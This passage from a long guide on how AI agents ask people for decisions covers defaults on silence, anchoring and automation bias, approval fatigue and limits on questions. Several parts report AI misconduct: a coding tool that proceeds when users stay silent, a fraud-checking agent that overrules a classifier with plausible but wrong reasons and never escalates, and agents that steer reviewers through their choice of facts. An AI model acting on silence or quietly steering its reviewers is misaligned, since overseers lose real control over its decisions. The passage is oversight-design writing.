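    "message": "What should a customer with both a coupon and the loyalty discount pay for a $100 basket? The specification gives $20 off for a coupon (section 4.2) and 10% off for loyalty members (section 4.3), but has no rule for both. Without a reply by 3 p.m., the agent will build the $80 version in the test shop. Changing it later takes one line.",
    "requestedSchema": {
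      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "price": {
          "type": "string",
          "title": "Price of the basket",
          "oneOf": [
            { "const": "loyalty_first", "title": "$70: both, loyalty discount first" },
            { "const": "coupon_first", "title": "$72: both, coupon first" },
            { "const": "larger_only", "title": "$80: only the larger discount" },
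            { "const": "other", "title": "Something else (explain below)" },
            { "const": "refer", "title": "Someone else decides (name them below)" }
          ]
        },
        "scope": {
          "type": "string",
          "title": "Where this applies",
          "oneOf": [
            { "const": "launch", "title": "Thursday's launch only" },
            { "const": "standing", "title": "All orders until someone changes it" }
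          ]
        },
        "note": { "type": "string", "title": "Explanation or name" }
      },
      "required": ["price"]
    }
  }
}
```

The form has no pre-filled price, so a developer who clicks "submit" without reading can't approve the agent's guess. The deadline and the default are in the message because the format has no fields for them. The developer can read them there, but the software that displays the form can't use them to sort requests or show a countdown. In AskUserQuestion, the three prices and "someone else decides" would use up all four options, and the application would have to supply "Other".

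### What to do when nobody answers

If the developer is likely to miss the deadline, the default is in effect the agent's decision. The answer the agent thinks most likely may not be the best default if some mistakes take longer to fix than others.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the discounts stack, making the price $72, and a 40% chance that only the larger one applies, making it $80. If it implements $72, it will also have to change the receipt and the sales report, and undoing those changes would take three hours. If it implements $80 and is wrong, the fix takes 30 minutes. The expected repair time is 0.4 × 180 = 72 minutes for $72 and 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes for $80, so the default should be $80 even though $72 is more likely to be right. Choosing the better default saves about 43 minutes on average if there is an 80% chance that the user won't reply, but only about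 five if the chance is 10%.

The request should state the default in terms the reviewer can check. If the right figure isn't $80, the reviewer has a reason to reply to "I'll build with $80 at 3 p.m." but not to "I'll proceed with a sensible assumption."

Software that acts on silence can also misjudge what the silence means. For a time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, continued on its own when a user didn't answer its question. nocode.tech reports that a user filed a complaint on July 2, 2026, which received 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. At first, users could turn the behavior off only with an undocumented setting that they learned about in the thread. About two days later, Anthropic changed the tool so that it waits unless the user chooses a time limit. Tsukuboshi explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude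 Code* that with a limit, the tool takes whichever option is already selected when time runs out, which may be one the user never chose.

A question can time out while the person is still answering it. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, tested this and reported the results in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a broken state*. The question timed out when the user had not touched it, when they had started typing an answer, and when they had selected an option but not yet pressed "Continue". A timer should at least restart when someone begins to type.

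In other cases, the person never had the chance to answer. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes a fix for sessions in which the question tool isn't available. Without the fix, the model could treat a question as delivered even though no screen would ever show it. An agent should therefore confirm that the request reached the reviewer before it starts the countdown to a default.

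### Why silence is not permission

These problems are tolerable when the default takes one line to change, but not when the step is irreversible, such as deleting customer records or charging cards, because the agent can infer little from silence about what the developer wants. Suppose the developer has an 80% chance of approving a deletion. A developer who approves replies in time 30% of the time, and one who objects, having more reason to hurry, replies in time 40% of the time. After a silence, the chance of approval is (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 82%, which leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that the developer would have said no.

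People also stay with defaults they would not have chosen. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed, while 82% of those who were donors by default remained donors. So when people leave a default unchanged, the result partly reflects the choice of whoever set it.

Even a much higher probability of approval wouldn't give the agent authority it lacks. The decision is reserved for a person so that the agent's estimate of the answer doesn't determine the outcome. Treating silence as approval would also give the agent an incentive to send requests when nobody is likely to read them.

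Several systems separate requests for permission from ordinary questions. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks before using a connected tool that is labelled destructive, even if the tool's other labels suggest that it is harmless. This protection depends on the tool's developer having applied the label. In Twilio's *Introducing A2H*, a request for authorization has its own message type. The example asks a traveller to approve a $450 flight from San Francisco to New York by replying YES. The request expires after 300 seconds, and the reply carries proof of who sent it. The IETF draft *CHEQ* (2025) adds that the confirmation process must not depend on the language model, so that the model's errors can't affect whether the person really agreed. A program outside the model should therefore block the action until it receives an explicit "yes".

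Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm. If the shop's security certificate expires at midnight and the agent has no permission to renew it, customers won't be able to pay. The agent still shouldn't treat silence as consent. It should contact a second person well before midnight, and the shop should decide in advance what the agent may do if it can't reach anyone, so that the agent has real permission from someone who had time to think about it.

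### Whether an answer sets a rule

When the developer replies "$80", the agent still has to work out whether the answer applies to this week's launch, all future orders, or every shop the company runs. An agent that interprets the answer too narrowly will ask the same question again next week, while one that interprets it too broadly will apply it to cases the developer never considered, and nobody will notice because the agent no longer asks.

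Software often asks for permission with three buttons. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the user can allow an action "once", "always" or not at all. If the user picks "always", the program saves a rule to a settings file, and later sessions skip the question for any action that matches the rule. How much the user has approved then depends on how the program defines a match. "Always allow deleting test orders" is much narrower than "always allow deleting files", but the button looks the same for both. The request should show the rule next to the button.

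The same documentation describes how a user can approve an action with changes, for instance by restricting a command to a safe folder. The program makes the change, and Claude sees the result but not that its command was changed. This works for a single command, but if the agent records the approval as a precedent, it will wrongly remember that the user approved the original command.

An example from Shahid and colleagues shows how easily a single answer becomes policy. An employee asks a human-resources chatbot whether parental leave covers adoption. The policy document doesn't explicitly address this, so the chatbot asks the HR team whether to treat adoption the same as a biological birth, treat it differently, or decide case by case. The default is case by case, which is cautious and denies nobody leave. An HR partner taps "yes, same" within 30 seconds. The program then stores the answer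 under a reference to the leave policy and quotes it to the next employee who asks.

This saves the HR team from answering the same question every few weeks, which is the example's purpose. But the question described one employee's situation, and none of the options mentioned a rule. The HR partner may have been thinking only of that employee, or may not have had the authority to set policy for a company of 500 people. The stored reference also implies that the policy document contains the answer, but the chatbot asked because the answer wasn't there.

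The agent can avoid this by asking about scope separately, as the `scope` item in the checkout form does, and by treating an answer as covering only the present case if the reviewer leaves that item blank. It should then store the decision together with what the reviewer saw:

| Item | Record for the checkout |
|---|---|
| Question | What should a customer with both discounts pay for a $100 basket? |
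| Options shown | $70, $72, $80, something else, someone else decides |
| Answer | $80, only the larger discount |
| How the agent got it | The developer selected it at 2:10 p.m. |
| Scope | All orders until someone changes it |
| Ask again if | The coupon or the loyalty discount changes |

The fourth line shows whether the developer answered or the agent used a default. If the developer had not replied, it would read "no reply by 3 p.m.", and the agent should not later cite $80 as the developer's decision. The last line matters when the shop replaces its loyalty discount with a points scheme. The agent's records will still contain the rule about combining discounts, but the developer made that rule when answering a question about a 10% discount.

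## Whether to show the system's own recommendation

The checkout agent could add a line to its request: "Recommended: $80." The developer could then approve the price in a second or two. The line might also expose a mistake. If it gives the reason for choosing $80, that the specification allows one discount per order, a developer who knows the specification is out of date can say so. Some builders insist on a recommendation. Jarmak requires one in every message that interrupts a person, along with the options and the reason the system can't decide alone, but has not measured whether the format works.

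The argument against showing a recommendation is that an agent usually asks because it is unsure, so the recommendations in its requests will be less reliable than the rest of its work, and a developer who accepts one quickly may be approving a guess.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency of people who see a suggested answer to shift their own judgment toward it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the wheel's number had nothing to do with the question.

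Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking. People may act on wrong advice or overlook something because the system didn't mention it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed that people with an automated aid in a simulated flight task missed far more of the events the aid failed to flag than people without one did.

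An AI's recommendation sways people most when they are unsure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 cases in which someone answered a question and then saw a different answer from an AI. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% of the time when they had been most confident. The analysis included only 27 people, but the pattern was clear.

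Anchoring on the system's recommendation makes the developer's answer less useful. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the basket should cost $80 and a 40% chance that it should cost $72, and that a developer who hasn't seen the recommendation is right 80% of the time. Following the developer's answer raises the agent's chance of being right from 60% to 80%. If the developer sees the recommendation, adopts it in a third of cases and answers independently in the rest, the chance of being right is 1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 80%, or about 73%, so a third of the benefit is lost.

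The agent may also give the reply too much weight. If the developer answers "$80" independently, the agent should become 86% confident in that price. If the developer sometimes adopts the recommendation, the agent should be only 74% confident after the same reply, because the developer may be repeating the agent's own guess.

### When the model is no better than a coin toss

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested the effect of showing people a model's predictions on cases it had deferred, or passed to a person because its own answer was likely to be unreliable. Each of the 198 participants, recruited online, looked at 80 deferred photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and judged whether each one contained an animal. They saw 20 with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's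 prediction, and 20 with both.

| Share of correct answers | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral notice hidden | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral notice shown | 61.9% | about 59% |

The approximate figures come from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Overall, participants were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the prediction and 60.2% when they didn't. The deferral notice had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who saw the notice expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder.

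The study does not show that a system should always hide its prediction, because the researchers chose photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. On a yes/no question, such a prediction is no more accurate than a coin toss, and people who are right 58% of the time on their own have nothing to gain, on average, from following it. They also had little reason to distrust the model, because it was right on nine of the ten practice photographs.

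A fairer test separates the cases in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. For a model that is right with probability p, the average effect is therefore

change in accuracy = 5.1p − 8.7(1 − p)

Showing the model's prediction would improve accuracy only if the model were right on more than 63% of the photographs it defers. In the full test set, it was right on 57.7% of them. At that rate, showing its prediction would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 points in the balanced set. Hiding the prediction still looks slightly better for this model, but the difference is too small to support a general rule.

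Wrong predictions did more harm than right ones did good because the photographs that were difficult for the model were also difficult for people. Without seeing the prediction, people already agreed with the model on 70% of the photographs it got right, but on only 45% of those it got wrong. Showing a right prediction could therefore improve a smaller share of answers than showing a wrong one could spoil. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data, other uses or more expert reviewers.

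### When the model is better than the reviewer

Recommendations instead improved accuracy in a test reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The test used 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, with material ranging from long texts to graduate-level science. Laypeople answering alone got 28.4% right, while those who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, got 38.3% right.

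Here the model was correct 37.7% of the time, more often than the people, so following it usually helped. When the model was right, its suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and their accuracy did not change significantly (19.3% to 24.6%).

The combined score of 38.3% is barely above the model's own 37.7%. The suggestions made people more accurate, but a company would have done almost as well using the model's answers alone. Designers of a request should therefore compare the reviewer's answer with what the system would have done without review, as well as with the reviewer's unaided answer.

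*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for deciding when to show people extra information. The rule uses estimates of how often people err with and without the information in each kind of case, and favors showing it where they would err less often with it. If the system can show the information in only a limited share of cases, it should pick those with the largest expected benefit. The paper proves that this policy is the best possible when the estimates are right, but also that errors in the estimates can make it worse than never showing anything.

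The rule needs past cases that some people judged with the recommendation and others without it. A company that handles thousands of similar refund requests could collect such cases. The checkout agent has no such record, so it has to estimate more roughly whether the developer is more likely than the agent to answer correctly.

### Withholding a prediction also sends a message

If bad recommendations mislead people, a system could hide the doubtful ones and show the rest. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these. The clinicians had to decide which of the three to treat.

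Each clinician worked through three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each disease. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of unreliable ones. They used the known diagnoses to choose the unreliable set, which contained every wrong prediction and enough right ones to make up about 11% of the set. The results below cover only the decisions where the prediction was in this set.

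| | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a disease the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a disease the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The 12-point drop in accuracy when the clinicians saw the predictions shows how much harm bad advice can do. The table leaves out the decisions where the AI's advice was good, so the drop doesn't measure the average effect of using this AI. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy and brought unnecessary treatment back to normal. But clinicians still missed about as many diseases as when they saw the wrong predictions, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral didn't indicate whether the patient had the disease.

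Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as "no diagnosis", or that the diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily. In an exploratory analysis, the miss rate was 13 percentage points higher than when working alone for clinicians who had never used such tools, and two points higher for those who had. Experience with AI may help, although the experienced group also differed in age and training. Instruction alone may not be enough. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by Qazi and colleagues in which biased or overconfident output lowered clinicians' accuracy even after training in AI literacy.

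The deferral notice helped in the Serengeti experiment, where each photograph came with only one question. In the clinical study, other predictions for the same patient stayed visible, which made the missing ones look meaningful. An agent that recommends answers to two of its three questions may similarly lead the developer to neglect the third. Giving recommendations for all three or for none would be safer.

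### A good explanation for a wrong answer

Designers often hope that explanations will help reviewers catch bad recommendations, but this works only if the explanations for wrong answers are visibly weaker.

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), Sharma tested an agent on 60 simulated money transfers, half of them fraudulent, that a conventional classifier had found hard to judge. The agent, built on Llama 3.3 70B, could look up the transaction, the classifier's score, the accounts involved and similar past cases before giving a verdict and a written rationale. It was right on 39 cases (65.0%), while the classifier alone would have been right on 43 (71.7%). The agent overruled the classifier in eight cases and was wrong in six of them, each time with a coherent rationale.

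One case was a withdrawal of 411,566.70 to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier estimated a 68% chance of fraud. The agent acknowledged that this score was its strongest evidence and that the nine senders could be suspicious, but it judged the transfer legitimate because the most similar past case was too. Everything it reported was true, but the transfer was fraudulent. The agent had given one weak fact too much weight, as it did in all eight disagreements.

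Eight disagreements are too few to show that the agent was worse than the classifier, since coin tosses would produce six or more errors out of eight about 14% of the time. The study also used an older model and had no human reviewers. But it shows that a wrong verdict can come with accurate facts and sound-looking reasons. The agent could have escalated any of the 60 cases to a person but never did, so escalation didn't flag its wrong verdicts either.

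### Steering without a recommendation

Removing the line "Recommended: $80" doesn't make a request neutral, because the agent can still steer the developer through its choice of facts. For the conflict between the specification and the test, it could write:

> The specification allows one discount per order. Applying both would cost the shop another $8 on a $100 basket. Should this basket cost $80, or something else?

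It could also write:

> The order-page test expects both discounts. The customers affected are the shop's most loyal. Should this basket cost $72, or something else?

Both messages can be true, yet a developer with no firm view would probably answer $80 to the first and $72 to the second. Each message leaves out the main fact on the other side and offers the competing price only as "something else". The agent may not intend this. If it has spent two hours building the $80 version, its notes will contain more reasons for $80.

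The experiments above suggest that such choices affect people's decisions. Clinicians undertreated the diseases for which the AI gave no score. Xu and colleagues noticed that people tended to fix on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. On 18 questions where neither suggestion was right, the majority still answered correctly. But on 15 others, the group working unaided had the right answer and the group that saw the suggestions did not.

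A developer could test whether an agent's requests steer people by removing any explicit recommendation, giving the requests to a separate model, and asking it which answer the agent prefers. If the model guesses correctly much more often than chance, the requests still imply a recommendation. No experiment has yet shown that people give better answers to requests that pass this test.

### Reducing the pull

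The most direct remedy is to ask for the reviewer's judgment before showing the system's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment with the X-ray. Others recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the assessment and could change their minds.

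People who answered first agreed less with the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and they rarely revised their answers. They took no longer overall, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. So answering first mostly makes people keep their own answer and does not make them better at telling good advice from bad. This helps when the reviewer knows more than the system and hurts when the system knows more, as it did in this study.

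Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments with mixed results. One found a marginal gain in accuracy, one found no difference, and one found less reliance on wrong advice. The third, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer. Jarmak reports that these methods reduced overreliance among the 199 participants, while explanations did not, but that people liked the most effective methods least. A company that judges its request forms by user satisfaction may therefore remove the methods that best reduce overreliance.

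For the checkout, the form could reveal the agent's preference after the developer selects a price but before they submit it. The agent should settle its preference before it sees that selection, because an agent that changes its recommendation to match the developer's answer provides no second opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns this problem in medicine, where a doctor who gives an opinion first influences the AI's advice. If the form stores the developer's answers from before and after the reveal, the shop can later check whether the changes people made were improvements.

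Another remedy is to give the strongest case against the recommendation. The best evidence for this comes from outside AI. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. The suggested price had much less influence on experts who first had to name reasons why it might be wrong. Those experts came up with the reasons themselves, though, and reading a paragraph the agent has written may have a weaker effect.

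The counterargument is more useful if the reviewer can check it. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or mistakes had worse consequences. Explanations helped only when they changed the balance between that effort and those consequences. So "the order-page test expects $72", with a link to the test, is better than "there is some evidence for stacking". An agent that can't find any case against its recommendation should say where it looked.

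A "none of these" option is easy to add and sometimes essential, but it is a weak defense on its own. People in the test by Xu and colleagues could reject both suggestions but often failed to. The option probably works better when the request includes a specific reason to use it, such as "The agent could not see marketing's plans for the loyalty program."

### What happens after the reviewer answers

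Even a question without a recommendation can make people less critical later. In an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three prepared plans, one for each decision. Two of the plans broke a requirement that participants could see on the screen. For example, one recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one.

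| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly. Among them, 60% accepted a plan with an error in a part the questions had covered, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. A user who had said they wanted to install the lock themselves saw this preference in the plan and was then more likely to miss the late delivery.

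The plans followed people's answers, as they would in practice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a plan that fits. The choices were also imaginary. But the result matters for any agent that asks a question and later hands over its work. A developer who chose $80 may see $80 on the finished page and not notice that the page also accepts expired coupons. Zheng and colleagues propose that systems run extra checks on the parts they asked about, where users may look least carefully. When handing over the work, the agent can also list the requirements it tested, instead of reporting only that it followed the developer's answer. Neither idea has experimental support yet.

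### Which requests should carry a recommendation

The answer depends mainly on what the system needs from the reviewer.

| What the reviewer supplies | When to show a recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | Not before the reviewer answers | People who know the fact don't need it, and people who don't may repeat it |
| A preference | After the reviewer answers, or on request | The system is asking what the reviewer wants |
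| Permission | From the start, with the strongest reason to refuse | Asking to take an action already implies that the system favors it |
| A judgment of an output | After the reviewer records a verdict | The system made the work and may miss its own mistakes |

When a support agent lacks only the authority to approve a refund, hiding its proposal would just make the reviewer repeat the work. The same applies when a person must make the decision but tests on similar cases show that the system is more accurate than its reviewers. If nothing requires a person to decide, the company should consider whether to send the request.

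In the studies by Rosenthal and Dey, seeing the machine's prediction helped people label data. A list of options might have helped them as much, so the studies don't necessarily contradict the first row.

In the checkout request, a developer who reads that the agent will build the $80 version at 3 p.m. may still take $80 to be the agent's best guess. The developer needs to know the default, so the agent should explain why it chose it: "Without a reply, the agent will build the $80 version because it is the quickest to change, not because it is most likely to be right."

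## Limiting how often, when and in what order reviewers are asked

The checkout agent's request may be one of ten waiting for the developer by eleven in the morning. Even if all ten are clear, neutral and worth answering, they take time from the developer's own work, and the developer is likely to read the tenth less carefully than the first.

### Interruptions and approval fatigue

Interruptions can harm people without making their work slower or worse. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They made up for the interruptions by working faster, but experienced more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. A company that measures only how much its developers finish could therefore keep sending them more requests without noticing a problem.

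Careless reading is easier to measure, at least for permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one command after another stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless reading, because most of the commands are safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they don't approve every kind of request so readily. Some of the gap arises because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

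Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked through fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

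Frequent prompts can also leave people with less control, because they respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

On Anthropic's individual and team plans, a classifier now checks each command by default. It blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking about each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but that can't explain so large a difference from 13.6%. The classifier can't authorize a decision that the shop has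 reserved for a person, so the agent must still ask that person. The classifier helps mainly by removing the routine prompts that would have made that person less attentive beforehand.

### A price for each question

Optional questions need a different remedy, because a program can't tell the agent what the developer wants. Zhang and colleagues, whose penalty score came up at the start, give each optional question a price that depends on its quality. Part of the price depends on the four tests of a worthwhile question described earlier:

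| Test | A question to the developer that fails it |
|---|---|
| The person has not already answered it | "Does the shop have a loyalty discount?", when the developer's first message described one |
| The agent can't look it up | "Which tests cover the coupon?" |
| The task needs the answer | "Will the shop sell gift cards next year?" |
| This person can answer it | "What is marketing's budget for discounts?" |

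A language model scores the question's value, v, from 0 to 10 using these tests. It also scores how easy the message is to read, r, from 0 to 20. The attention cost is then

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

The 1 is for the interruption itself. The first term in brackets adds at most one unit for poor wording, and the second adds at most one unit for a needless question.

Suppose the checkout agent sends a dense paragraph of jargon asking the developer to confirm something the specification already settles, and the message scores r = 8 and v = 3. It uses 1 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.3 units. A plain question about the missing discount rule, with r = 18 and v = 9, uses 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. Two questions this good would use 2.4 units, only 0.1 more than the bad one.

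This score matched human judgments 75% of the time in the earlier comparison, where two professional annotators read 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. The number of questions alone is evidently a weak guide to how tiring a conversation is. In another 60 pairs, where the number differed, the annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring in only 62.5% of judgments, again leaving out ties.

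Most of the agreement came from the value score, which alone identified the more tiring conversation 73.6% of the time. Ease of reading alone did so 57.3% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. But the paired conversations barely differed in ease of reading, so the study had little chance to detect its effect and doesn't show that wording is unimportant.

### What a limit saves and what it loses

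Zhang and colleagues then tested interruption budgets of one, two and three optional questions per task. Eight models handled retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks for simulated customers, who revealed their preferences only when asked. Once an agent had used its budget, the program blocked further optional questions and prompted it to continue with the information it had.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Total reward kept | Kept of what asking adds |
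|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The two right-hand columns describe the same results. With no limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per task and earned an average reward of 49.4 out of 100. Agents that never asked earned about 35, so asking added about 14 points. A limit of one question lowered the average reward by 7.1 points, which is 14% of the total but half of what asking added. The last column is more useful for a company deciding on a question budget, because agents earn the first 35 points without asking anything.

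Whether a limit is worth the lost reward depends on how much people value their attention. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points of reward per unit of reviewer attention, roughly half the average for agents with no limit. The three-question limit is better for anyone who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention.

An instruction was a poor substitute for enforcement. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%.

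The best limit also varies with the task and the model. In shopping, a limit of one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, because a shopper can state several preferences in one reply. In the other three areas, it kept between 20% and 35%. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Limiting GPT-4.1 to one question would lose little, but GPT-6-Astra scored 12.8 points lower with a limit of one than with a limit of two. A model that asks well should have a higher limit, even though a model that asks badly will try to ask more questions.

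These budgets do not address approval fatigue, because they exempt required identity checks and confirmations, which averaged about 3.7 per conversation and outnumbered the optional questions. If each required exchange also counts as one unit, the savings in attention fall to 38%, 27% and 17%. An agent that has used up its budget must still ask before it deletes customer records, so the only way to reduce such requests is to change which actions need permission.

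### Choosing which questions to keep

A flat limit controls how many questions an agent asks but not which ones. In principle, a rule based on the value of information should do better, because the agent would ask only when the expected benefit outweighed the drawbacks of asking. Zhang and colleagues adapted Dong and colleagues' method. In their version, the agent asked a question when it expected the best one to raise the probability of its leading guess about what the user wanted by more than about 27 percentage points.

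The rule didn't reduce the demand on reviewers' attention, and average reward fell from 49.4 to 47.4. In a sample of its decisions, 82% of the best questions passed the threshold, and the model's estimates of their value didn't correlate with the judge's scores. Stricter thresholds reduced the number of questions, but three GPT models then earned 3 to 4 points less than under a flat limit that took the same amount of attention. The adaptation may be at fault, because it measured how much more certain the agent would become, not how much better its decision would be. The stacking and receipt questions showed that these are different. The result shows that a formula can't compensate for poor estimates, but it isn't evidence against Dong and colleagues' method on the tasks they designed it for.

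A simpler check worked better. Before sending a question, the agent called the same model a second time to compare the question with a word-for-word record of what the user had said and a summary of what the tools had found. The second call could approve, rewrite or block the question. At the same limits, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13%. Reward was about the same as for agents that used the same amount of attention without the review. The review removed 20% of the questions with a value score of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a score of 8 or more. It added about eight seconds of waiting per conversation.

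Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions alike and slightly lowered reward. In telecom tasks with GPT-6-Astra, the rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% without the memory, 18% when the review could see more of the recent conversation, and 1% with the memory. A judge model from another company found a much smaller gain in question value, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

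### Requirements that nobody asked about

Measuring the questions an agent asks doesn't show which ones it should have asked and didn't. Zhang and colleagues could measure this gap in the shopping tasks because each simulated shopper had about seven requirements that the opening request left out. With no limit on questions, agents learned only 31% of these requirements. With limits of one to three questions, they learned 28% on average, and with the memory review, 23%. The agents therefore asked these shoppers too little, and the memory review made this worse even though it improved the average question.

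The review had treated facts about products as the user's preferences. For example, if a product page listed the available waist sizes, the review blocked the question of which size the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues changed the rule so that, to block a question, the review had to cite the user's earlier answer, name a tool that would return the answer, or explain why no answer would change what the agent did. On three GPT models, the share of questions blocked fell from 29% to 10% and reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2. The change seemed to lower performance in early tests on retail tasks, so they used it only for shopping.

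A team that sets an interruption budget should also check what its agents fail to ask. One way is to keep a sample of finished tasks, list the decisions the agent made by guessing, and ask the person which ones they would have wanted to make.

All of these results come from simulated customers, and they depend on how those customers are told to behave. With a limit of one question, adding the memory review to GPT-6-Astra raised reward by 11.7 points when customers gave only the details the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Simulated customers also don't get tired, so the experiment couldn't show whether people answer better when agents ask them less. The evidence on burden comes from two annotators who read finished transcripts, and they might have judged the conversations differently if they had taken part in them.

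### When an agent should stop searching and ask

A budget for each task also doesn't account for other agents that need the same person's attention. Wang and colleagues model agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one fact or preference and has some work that doesn't depend on it. In each period, the agent can search the records, do some of that work, or wait, and it can submit a question at any time. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question per period. Delay, searching, notifying the person and answering each carry a penalty, and the aim is to minimize the total across all tasks.

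Searching becomes less promising each time it fails. Let p be the probability that the records hold the answer and α the probability that one search finds an answer that is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The bottom line is the probability that k searches would all fail, either because the answer isn't in the records or because the agent missed it each time. The top line is the probability that the agent missed it k times and then finds it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the values are:

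| Failed searches | Calculation | Chance that the next search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 / 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.15 / 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.075 / 0.55 | 0.14 |

Suppose the agent has no other work, its question is already waiting, and the person is away. Another search is worth its cost if

q(k) × (cost of answering + cost of delay per period / a) > cost of a search

where a is the probability that the person is available in a given period, so that 1/a is the expected wait. If answering and each period of delay cost 1 and the person is available half the time, finding the answer saves 1 + 2 = 3. If a search costs 0.1, the agent should continue until its chance of success drops below about 3%, which happens after five failures.

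The agent should search longer before asking when the penalty for notifying the person is higher. In the same example, it should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the penalty is 3, and after three if it is 8.

### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

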